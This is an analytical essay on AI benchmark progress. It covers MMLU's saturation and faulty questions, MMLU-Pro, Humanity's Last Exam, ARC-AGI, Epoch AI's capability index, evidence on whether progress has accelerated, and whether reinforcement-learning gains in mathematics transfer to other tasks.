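In the original setup, the prompt contained up to five solved examples, then the new question and the word "Answer". The model did not write out any reasoning, and its answer was whichever of the letters A to D it gave the highest probability.

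### The rise from 44% to 92.5%

The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9%. The three smaller versions scored between 25% and 26%, no better than guessing. If a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, its score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

so 43.9% corresponds to knowing about a quarter of the answers. Online crowd workers without specialist training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, but nobody actually did so. They combined the results of top exam candidates with educated guesses for subjects that had no such results.

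| Model | Date | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 2021 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 67.6% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.4% |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 90.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 90.4% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 92.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 92.5% |

The later scores come from websites that track benchmark results. The scores for Gemini Ultra, Claude and GPT-4.1 are from *MMLU* on There's AI For That, the o1-preview score is from Thompson's *Mapping IQ, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE*, and the GPT-5 score is from *MMLU* on LLM Stats. Developers used different prompts, so a difference of a point or two means little, but the slowdown is still clear. The best score rose by more than 42 points in the three years up to GPT-4 and by only about 6 in the next two and a half years.

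The leading laboratories seem to have stopped reporting MMLU scores during 2025, though they didn't agree on a date. OpenAI still reported one for GPT-4.1 that April. The chart on There's An AI For That runs to April 2026, but its highest scores date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 ranks first among the 100 models on LLM Stats, although OpenAI and its rivals have since released much stronger models.

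### Errors put a ceiling on the score

One reason scores flattened is that some questions are faulty. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts re-examine 100 questions from each subject, 5,700 in all. The experts checked whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key listed that option. They also looked for each question's original source. After weighting each subject by its size, the researchers estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions were flawed.

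The share of flawed questions varies widely by subject. The experts found problems in 57% of the virology questions, 26% of those on logical fallacies and 25% of those on college chemistry, but none in nine other subjects, including philosophy and college physics. Many of the flaws came from careless copying. In some chemistry questions, part of the question had become option A, and option D was missing. An econometrics question referred to a missing equation.

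A perfect model would lose a mark whenever the answer key was wrong. If a share $w$ of the keys were wrong and the test had no other faults, the model would score $1-w$. Gema and colleagues found wrong keys in 1.42% of questions, which would limit the score to 98.6%. On the other kinds of flawed question, a perfect model may still happen to choose the option in the key. If a flaw affects a share $e_i$ of the questions, and the model matches the key on a fraction $q_i$ of those, its score is

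$$1-\sum_i e_i(1-q_i)$$

The table assumes that the model guesses when no option is right or the question is unclear, and that it chooses between two options when several are right.

| Flaw | Share of questions | Chance of matching the key | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42% | 0% | 1.42 |
| No right option | 0.62% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Several right options | 1.54% | 50% | 0.77 |
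| Unclear question or options | 2.91% | 25% | 2.18 |
| Total | 6.49% | | 4.84 |

Under these assumptions, a perfect model would score 95.2%. It would score 97.3% if it interpreted every unclear question correctly, and 93.5% if it matched the answer key on none of the flawed questions.

GPT-5's score of 92.5% is therefore about 1 to 5 points below the ceiling, whereas GPT-4's score was 7 to 11 points below it. The points lost to real mistakes fell by more than half between the two models, even though the score rose by only 6 points.

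A model could exceed the ceiling by learning the wrong answers in the key. Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on flawed law and formal logic questions as on sound ones, and suggested that the models might have memorised the flawed ones. Thompson puts the ceiling lower, at about 91%, but o1-preview and GPT-5 have both scored higher.

Flawed questions can also change how models rank. Ten leading models of 2024 scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the sound ones alone. Excluding the flawed questions moved Llama 3.1 405B from 16th place to joint first.

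### Wording and the order of the options

Rewording the prompt also changes the score, even though the wording has nothing to do with knowledge. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 reasonable prompt wordings and found that MMLU scores typically varied by 4 to 5 points, and by as much as 11. That is more than the spread among the record scores since the end of 2023.

Shuffling the options can have a larger effect. According to *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024), Llama 3 70B scored 68.7% on MMLU's problem-solving subjects under the usual scoring, but 57.7% on a measure that took shuffled answers into account. In *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), changing the answer format lowered the score of Phi-2, a small model, by 11 points on three subjects, leaving it barely above chance. The same change made almost no difference to Llama 2 7B, so the choice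 of format could also change which model scored higher.

Stronger models tend to be less sensitive to the order of the answer options. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) found that GPT-4 was still sensitive to order, but much less so than the older InstructGPT. A model can also become more consistent without scoring higher. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) counts the questions on which a model changes its answer when the options rotate. A two-stage answering method greatly reduced that count for a GPT model on MMLU but did not clearly change its accuracy.

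### Abilities that MMLU leaves out

MMLU tests whether a model can recognise the right answer to a short question. It doesn't test whether the model can plan and finish a job that takes hours, look up a missing fact, run a program, or notice and correct its own mistakes. The last of these was the main thing that RL improved in Zhu and colleagues' agents. A large gain in any of these abilities could leave the MMLU score unchanged.

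The scoring also rewards guessing over declining to answer. Suppose two models can each answer 80% of the questions correctly without guessing. One guesses on the rest and scores 85% on average, while the other declines to answer them and scores 80%. The second model may be more useful to someone who needs to know when to check its answers, but it ranks lower.

Hendrycks and colleagues examined this problem separately. GPT-3's average confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, depending on the subject. It was 97.5% confident that human body cells contain 23 chromosomes, but they contain 46, in 23 pairs.

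Models with similar scores can still differ greatly in calibration error, the gap between their stated confidence and their actual accuracy. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Gemini 3 Pro answered 48.2% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 46.8%, but their calibration errors were 49 and 32, respectively.

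### How MMLU-Pro changed the test

Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro to make room for further improvement. They gave MMLU to eight small models and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly. This removed 60% of the business questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions. They then added science and mathematics problems from other sources and used GPT-4 Turbo to write more wrong options, so that each question had up to ten options in total. Experts reviewed the results, with Gemini 1.5 Pro helping them find options marked wrong that were actually right. The finished test has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects.

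GPT-4o fell from 88.7% on MMLU to 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, and GPT-4 Turbo fell from 86.5% to 63.7%, so the gap between the two models grew from about 2 points to 9. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of four, which makes lucky guesses rarer. If GPT-4o guessed at random whenever it didn't know an answer, that change alone would have lowered its score only to about 86%. The rest of the fall must come from harder questions and more convincing wrong options. Changing the wording of the prompt typically moved MMLU-Pro scores by about 2 points, less than on MMLU.

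Reasoning also helps models much more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. Writing out the working raised GPT-4o's score by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro but only 1.5 on MMLU, and it lowered Llama 3 8B's MMLU score by 3.9 points. This suggests a second reason for MMLU's flat scores. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from training models to reason at length, but most MMLU questions depend on knowing a fact.

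MMLU-Pro's extra room for improvement lasted less than two years. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score in early 2026, at 91.2%, and the top 15 models all scored at least 87%. It is unclear how much room remains. Wang and colleagues examined 120 of GPT-4o's wrong answers and attributed only 2% to faulty answer keys. At that rate, faulty keys would cost a model about half a point on the whole test. Gema and colleagues say that some of MMLU's errors survived into MMLU-Pro, and Thompson puts MMLU-Pro's ceiling at about 90%.

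Whether MMLU-Pro can still separate the best models depends on how one measures uncertainty. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest score it allows. If the models bunch together well below that ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model may still pull ahead. They measure how closely the top scores cluster with the index

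$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the scores of the first and fifth models and SE is the standard error of the difference. An index near 1 means that the models are hard to tell apart. On this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied had high or very high saturation.

But Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test with $n$ questions had only $\sqrt{n}$, so MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions count as about 110. With the early 2026 scores, the 2.6-point gap between first and fifth place gives $S \approx 0.67$, just below their threshold of 0.7 for high saturation. If every question counted, the gap would be more than six standard errors and $S$ would be practically zero.

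They chose the square root so that a few enormous tests would not dominate the results. This is a strong assumption, and when they counted every question, only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same rating. Prompt wording also adds uncertainty, since a gap of 2.6 points is only slightly larger than the effect of rewording the prompt.

### Does a flat score mean that progress has stopped?

PYMNTS's *AI Progress Shifts Beyond Raw Data and Computing Power* quotes Adnan Masood, chief architect at the technology company UST, who described improvements as "flattening" because MMLU scores had risen from 43.9% to 86.4% and then stopped at about 90%. Masood also cited tests of mathematics and programming, and the article reports that new reasoning methods were still improving models. But scores on harder tests rose sharply, which would not be expected if progress had stopped altogether.

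| Test | Earlier best score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2%, with tools |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% to 100%, depending on set-up |

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced HLE, reported a starting score of 8% on the test's specialist questions. Stanford HAI reports that leading models gained 30 points in one year, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

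HLE's makers accepted only questions that the leading models of the time had failed, so the first scores were bound to be very low. Claude Fable 5.2 also had tools, and using them well is a different kind of progress from knowing more. Both facts make the size of the 66-point rise harder to interpret, but neither means that scores have plateaued.

HLE may now be approaching its own ceiling. Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions. They verified 668 without changes, corrected 1,143 and couldn't resolve the remaining 689. Many of the corrections affected only the explanation of an answer, which doesn't count towards the score. Experts made the final decisions, but they also saw answers from leading models, which may have biased some corrections towards what models tend to answer.

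Models gained 30 to 40 points on questions with a corrected problem or answer, and 8 to 12 points on the full set. For most models, the ratio of these gains implies that the corrections affected about 26% of the questions in the comparison, which used only questions without images. A model that answered every other question correctly but matched the old answer key on none of the corrected ones would score about 74% on the original test.

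Claude Fable 5.2 scored almost exactly 74%. The match may be a coincidence, and 74% isn't a firm limit, because some corrections fixed only the notation and earlier models matched the old key on 8% to 20% of the affected questions. But if HLE scores now level off, faulty questions will be a likely cause, as they were on MMLU.

The ARC-AGI tests require little specialist knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, the model sees a few examples of coloured grids changed by a hidden rule, and has to apply the rule to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and its GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. A model couldn't make that gain by learning more facts of the kind MMLU tests.

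ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. At its launch in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, while leading models scored under 1%. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reported that by November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The difference came from the software around the model, so neither score measures the model alone. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up.

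Together, these results show that MMLU's plateau doesn't imply a general one, but they are much weaker evidence that progress is broad. HLE and ARC-AGI require quite different abilities, but both have definite answers that a program can mark, and developers know that the public watches these scores. Neither test measures how well a model handles a vague request or a job with no agreed right answer.

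Language models can still have large gaps in simple skills. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Yet in Stanford HAI's 2026 report, the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

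## Do gains on different benchmarks go together?

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and the ARC-AGI tests rose together in 2025 and 2026, although the tests have little in common. Checking whether this is typical requires results from many tests, but models released a few years apart often weren't evaluated on any of the same ones. Researchers have therefore tried to put all models and tests on a single scale. If one number per model predicts most of its scores, gains on different benchmarks tend to go together.

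### Putting many tests on one scale

The best-known scale comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They gave each model $m$ an ability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

The score follows an S-curve, with log-odds equal to $\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)$. A model whose ability $C_m$ matches the test's difficulty $D_b$ scores 50%, and the slope $\alpha_b$ determines how fast scores rise around that point. Psychologists use a similar method, item response theory, to compare people who took different exams.

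The table applies the formula to two hypothetical tests, both with a slope of 4. The abilities are Ho and colleagues' estimates for real models.

| Model | Ability | Easier test (difficulty 1.2) | Harder test (difficulty 2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 12% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 97% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | Over 99% | 90% |

GPT-5 scores less than 3 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the easier test and 41 points higher on the harder one, though the gain in ability is the same.

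An old, easy test and a new, hard one can be put on the same scale if some models have taken both. Suppose both tests have a slope of 1. On the easy test, an old model scores 50% and a middling one scores 88%, which puts the middling model 2 units ahead. On the hard test, the middling model scores 27% and a new model scores 73%, which puts the new model 2 units ahead of the middling one. The new model is therefore 4 units ahead of the old one, even though the two never took the same test.

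Ho and colleagues fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit in the table equals about 24 ECI points. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

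A single number for each model's ability accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. It also tracked METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks did, accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

The prediction errors also differ by company. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two companies train their models for different things.

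### How closely do the scores agree?

A simpler check is to ask whether two tests put models in the same order. Rank correlation measures this, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median of 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (The notes on method give 15 benchmarks and swap the two category figures, which looks like a slip.)

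If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that two tests rank a random pair of models in the same order roughly 77% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated tests. The figure is about 80% for tests in the same category and about 75% for tests in different categories, so sharing a category makes surprisingly little difference.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to look for structure beyond the general trend. This method first finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation among models. It then finds another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

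The largest component explained about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well across the benchmarks. The next component was much smaller and only just distinguishable from noise. Its weights were positive for tests of agentic tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, and negative for tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. A colleague of Burnham's said of this component, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

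Burnham had to estimate many missing scores before he could run the analysis, and he based each estimate on the most similar models. This probably makes the data look more orderly than they are, since such estimates can't reveal a model's unexpected weaknesses.

### One ability or many?

Burnham offers two explanations for the general component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can raise only that ability, and doing so improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all these abilities at once.

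Scores on different benchmarks can be correlated whether progress is broad or developers improve unrelated abilities at the same time. Suppose developers release many models at each of ten steps in time, and each step adds one point to each of two unrelated abilities. Individual models also vary randomly around this trend, separately for each ability, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. Across all ten steps, the two abilities have a correlation of 0.73, the same as Epoch AI's median, even though neither affects the other. The correlation falls to 0.18 among models from the last three steps and to zero among models from a single step.

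Comparing only models of the same age would therefore remove some of the false agreement between benchmarks, but not all of it. Only rich developers can afford to work on every ability, so even among models released on the same day, some would still tend to do better than others on every benchmark.

Burnham suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for, and checking whether models' scores on it follow their general ability. In the deep world they should, while in the contingent world there would be little reason to expect a better general-purpose model to do better. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would bias the choice of test.

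A controlled experiment would be more direct. A developer could give one of two copies of a model extra training in programming, then compare the two on tasks far removed from programming. This would measure how a gain in one ability affects the others, which a table of finished models cannot show.

Burnham counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agents that write software and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Whether abilities are linked matters for forecasts. If they are mostly separate, models can still improve broadly, but only while developers keep paying to improve each one.

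### Size, dates and missing scores

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. A mathematics benchmark has it if scores reflect mathematical ability and not, for instance, memory of the questions. Construct validity is also an issue for a component extracted from many benchmarks, because the calculation doesn't show what the component represents.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applied the methods psychologists normally use to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The dominant factor seemed mainly to reflect model size. Similarly, if someone tested children aged 6 to 16 in spelling and swimming, older children would do better at both, and the analysis would find a general factor that was mostly age.

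Kearns's alternative to the standard factor model assumes that a language model's size influences several abilities, and that those abilities, plus measurement error, determine its scores. It fitted the data better than the standard factor model and predicted results on unseen tests better than a rival method based on scaling laws. The dominant factor found by the standard model disappeared. Bigger language models still did better on many tests at once, so the gains did go together. But a factor that reflects size is better evidence of what developers spent than of how one ability supports another.

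The strength of the general factor may also change over time. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five well-known benchmarks. In human intelligence tests, the general factor usually explains 40% to 60%. Krakauer points out that successive models, unlike people, are not independent samples, because developers design each one to beat the last. Early models therefore score low across the benchmarks and later ones score high, which strengthens the factor.

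Krakauer then split the models by period and used four benchmarks. The main component explained 92% of the variance from March 2023 to March 2024, then 80%, and then 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. He interprets this as growing specialisation beneath the general trend, but acknowledges that the last figure rests on only four models. With so few, the largest component would explain roughly 60% of the variance even if the four tests were unrelated. The fall is consistent with specialisation, but it could be chance.

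Small samples affect Epoch AI's correlations as well. Some pairs of benchmarks shared as few as five models, and two unrelated tests run on five models will show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. A wide span of release dates can also raise the correlations. Epoch AI notes that METR's results cover models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

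The choice of tests adds a further bias. Developers may publish only flattering results, or train for the benchmarks that people watch. Epoch AI runs many tests itself and uses independent leaderboards, which addresses selective reporting but not training for the test. Its collection also leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so a high correlation within it is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

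No single order of benchmark difficulty fits both people and models. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy but do no better than guessing on GPQA's science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. Researchers therefore extended the index in 2026 from one ability to four and fitted groups of people alongside the models. The four roughly covered abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks for agents, and older question-and-answer tests. This version predicted held-out scores better than a single ability did.

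It estimates that in late August 2026 the best models were ahead of every group of people on scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. They had about caught up with skilled generalists on agent tasks and still trailed experts on puzzles, though this estimate predates GPT-6.2 Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-2. The human groups' positions are uncertain because only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and four of ten runs of the calculation placed the groups differently, mainly on agent tasks. The runs agreed on what the four abilities were only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that a new release probably improves on its predecessor. The second assumption builds in some of the joint progress that the analysis might otherwise have tested.

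### Is a point always worth the same?

Even if one number were enough to rank models, the gaps between their scores might mean little. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. But an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the equal steps come from the logistic curve Epoch AI chose, and that the benchmark results can't confirm them.

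A change of units shows the problem. Replace each ability $C$ with $A=e^{C}$ and each difficulty $D$ with $B=e^{D}$. The formula for the score becomes

$$\text{score}=\frac{A^{\alpha}}{A^{\alpha}+B^{\alpha}}$$

and it predicts exactly the same scores as before. But an ability that rises steadily on the original scale now rises exponentially. On the original scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is 0.49 and the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is 0.56, so the two are nearly equal. On the new scale they are 3.1 and 6.1. No benchmark result can show which version is the true one.

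The essay argues that time horizons don't solve the problem, even though they have natural units. METR estimated the 50% horizon at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one minor upgrade would have added more than all previous progress in AI.

Conclusions about returns to compute also depend on the scale used to measure ability. Ho and colleagues found that ability rises with the logarithm of training compute. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, ten times the compute added an average of about 0.39 units of ability, or roughly 9 ECI points. Each tenfold increase adds the same amount on that scale, but on the exponential scale it multiplies ability by about 1.5, so each increase adds more than the last. On both scales, each extra unit of compute still adds less than the one before.

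Some conclusions hold however the index is rescaled, such as the order of the models. A sudden change of pace also remains under any smooth rescaling, because the slopes just before and just after the change are stretched by the same factor. If progress on the index abruptly doubled in speed, it would also double in speed on the rescaled index. But a gradual acceleration can disappear, since the right rescaling can turn a gentle curve into a straight line.

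### Has progress sped up since 2024?

Ho and colleagues found a break in the trend around April 2024, after which the best models improved 1.95 times as fast. However, in simulated data with no acceleration, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

The latest estimate uses data from September 2026. Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the record-setting reasoning models since September 2024. The index rose by 6 points a year for the models without reasoning and 14 for the reasoning models. Reasoning models also began about 5 points higher, which equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate.

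The figure of 6 points a year is probably a little low because the fitted line starts with GPT-4, an unusually strong model for its time. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while no later model up to mid-2026 led for much more than three months. GPT-4 is 3 points above the line, and starting with such a strong model makes the trend look flatter. In an earlier analysis with data going back to December 2021, Epoch AI found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after, though it warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. In both analyses, the recent pace is roughly twice the earlier one.

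In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. The trend for reasoning models had predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% range for the next record of about 164 to 174, so the result was at the very top of that range. Earlier in the year the best models had fallen behind the trend, which rose to 164.5 between June and mid-August while no model beat Claude Fable 5's 162.5. Epoch AI noted that AI's own contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but called the new score "just one data point". It had just changed how it calculates the index, which moved scores by only about a point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

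The tests may explain part of the acceleration. According to the essay on the missing y-axis, many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models are especially good at these, so the index may have shifted towards their strengths just as they arrived. The newer tests also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. The slope in the formula fully corrects for this only if every test follows an S-curve of the same shape. METR's time horizons also began growing faster in 2024, but according to the essay they may share the same flaw, because METR's short and long tasks come from different collections.

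Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures and found that progress had sped up on three: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. These results are not independent confirmations, because the ECI includes some of the tests in the mathematics index. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted each measure nearly as well as a sudden break did, so the evidence doesn't establish an abrupt change that would remain however the measure was rescaled.

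The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, without outside tools. WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone unnoticed. Epoch AI suggests another explanation, that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks of this kind. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

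## Why might gains concentrate on some kinds of task?

Much of the evidence that progress has sped up comes from programming and mathematics. Models might do best on these tasks because training favours them, because written reasoning suits them, because developers pay for practice in them, or because the test questions have leaked. The cause matters because a model that has practised programming more than law really is better at programming, while one that has memorised a test's answers may not have improved at anything.

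### Training on answers that software can check

RL with verifiable rewards suits contest problems, which have definite answers, and programming exercises, which come with tests. A legal opinion or a conversation with a worried patient has neither. This limitation would hardly matter if training on mathematics made models better at everything, so researchers have looked for transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike those in the training data.

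*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most that excelled at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other subjects. Gains transferred more in models trained by RL than in models trained to imitate written solutions. To isolate the effect of the training method, the researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by RL, with a reward for each correct final answer, and another learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. The table shows averages over four tests of each kind.

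| Kind of test | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0%.)

RL on mathematics alone raised all three averages, but two tests account for most of the transfer. Scores rose from 10.7% to 65.4% on a planning test and from 10.0% to 28.2% on questions about a conversation. On the remaining tests, the RL model gained about 10 points in other reasoning and 4 on tasks that need little reasoning, compared with 26 in mathematics. The starting model, Qwen3-14B-Base, had only been pretrained, so its scores near 10% may partly reflect a failure to answer in the form the tests expected, which almost any further training could fix.

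Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found much less transfer in *Breaking Barriers*, which mostly avoided models that had started straight from pretraining. They compared 18 RL-trained models with the models they started from on 16 benchmarks. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points in the subjects each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. They also trained three copies of a small model on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on subjects that depend on knowledge. Training on mathematics improved programming and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Model size may explain some of the difference from Huan's result, since the small model had 1.5 billion parameters and 14 of the 18 others had 8 billion or fewer.

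The starting model matters in other ways too. Cheng and colleagues reused Huan's mathematics problems in 2026 to train both a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Cheng and colleagues explain this with their account of RL as a change in how often a model uses the strategies it already has. In an idealised version, the trained model picks a workable strategy on a new task with probability

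$$\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

where $S$ is the set of strategies that training on similar problems rewarded most, $M$ is the set that work on the new task, and $\pi_0$ is how often the original model would choose from a given set. Suppose the original model uses strategy A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, and mathematics rewards A and B equally. If only B works on the new task, the success rate rises from 30% to 37.5%. If only C works, it falls from 20% to zero. The same training can therefore help with one task and ruin another.

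Transfer may also depend on what the model saw in pretraining. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a collection of checkable problems called Guru and trained Qwen models on 3,000 examples from one domain at a time. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved whichever domain the models trained on. Performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting what a program will do barely improved unless the models trained on that kind of task. The researchers suggest that pretraining had already covered the first three domains heavily, so almost any RL could bring out what the model knew. Even in those domains, training in other subjects raised scores much less on harder tests.

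Some results show more transfer between kinds of task. *REASONING GYM* (2025), which uses a collection of automatically generated puzzles, reports that training on logic raised scores on pattern-recognition tasks by 13.3% and that training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8%. The games training had worked poorly on the games themselves, so the algebra gain probably did not come from skill at games. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates guaranteed levels of performance instead of raw scores, and reports that mathematics was the only kind of training that improved the guarantee in every other domain tested.

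RL doesn't need an automatic check, because developers can instead use a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to score whole answers. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts in several ways. The table compares mathematics problems marked by a program with ordinary chat requests scored by a reward model that never saw a correct answer.

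| Test | Before RL | Mathematics with a checker | Chat with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME (harder mathematics) | 7.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

Chat training nearly matched mathematics training on mathematics problems and did far better on open-ended requests. The improvement in mathematics came mainly from fewer reasoning errors rather than tidier answers. The open-ended scores are weaker evidence because they came from another language model, which may favor the same kinds of response as the reward model. Chat training still led on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting, at 77.0% against 62.8%. If these results hold for larger models, the need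 for checkable answers is a weaker reason for narrow gains than it first appears.

### Where written reasoning helps

RL-trained models write out their working, so they may improve most on tasks where this helps. Before reasoning models existed, people got a similar effect by asking a model to think step by step. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers that tested models with and without written working. Writing out the working added an average of 14.2 points in symbol manipulation, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8% with working and 56.1% without.

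The researchers then ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions and found the same pattern. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's answer. Writing out its working helped a model mainly with calculations, because it could record each intermediate result. It did little for questions that involve no calculation, such as where on a river one might fill a cup held upright, which requires knowing about waterfalls.

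Those models had not learned to reason through RL. Many newer ones let users switch reasoning on or off, and comparisons of the two settings show a less clear division between kinds of task. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy by 21.3% on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, and by 50.3% on FRAMES, which requires the model to combine several facts. Making the reasoning even longer helped much less. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more false answers with reasoning on, partly because it had declined to answer over 58% of the questions with reasoning off.

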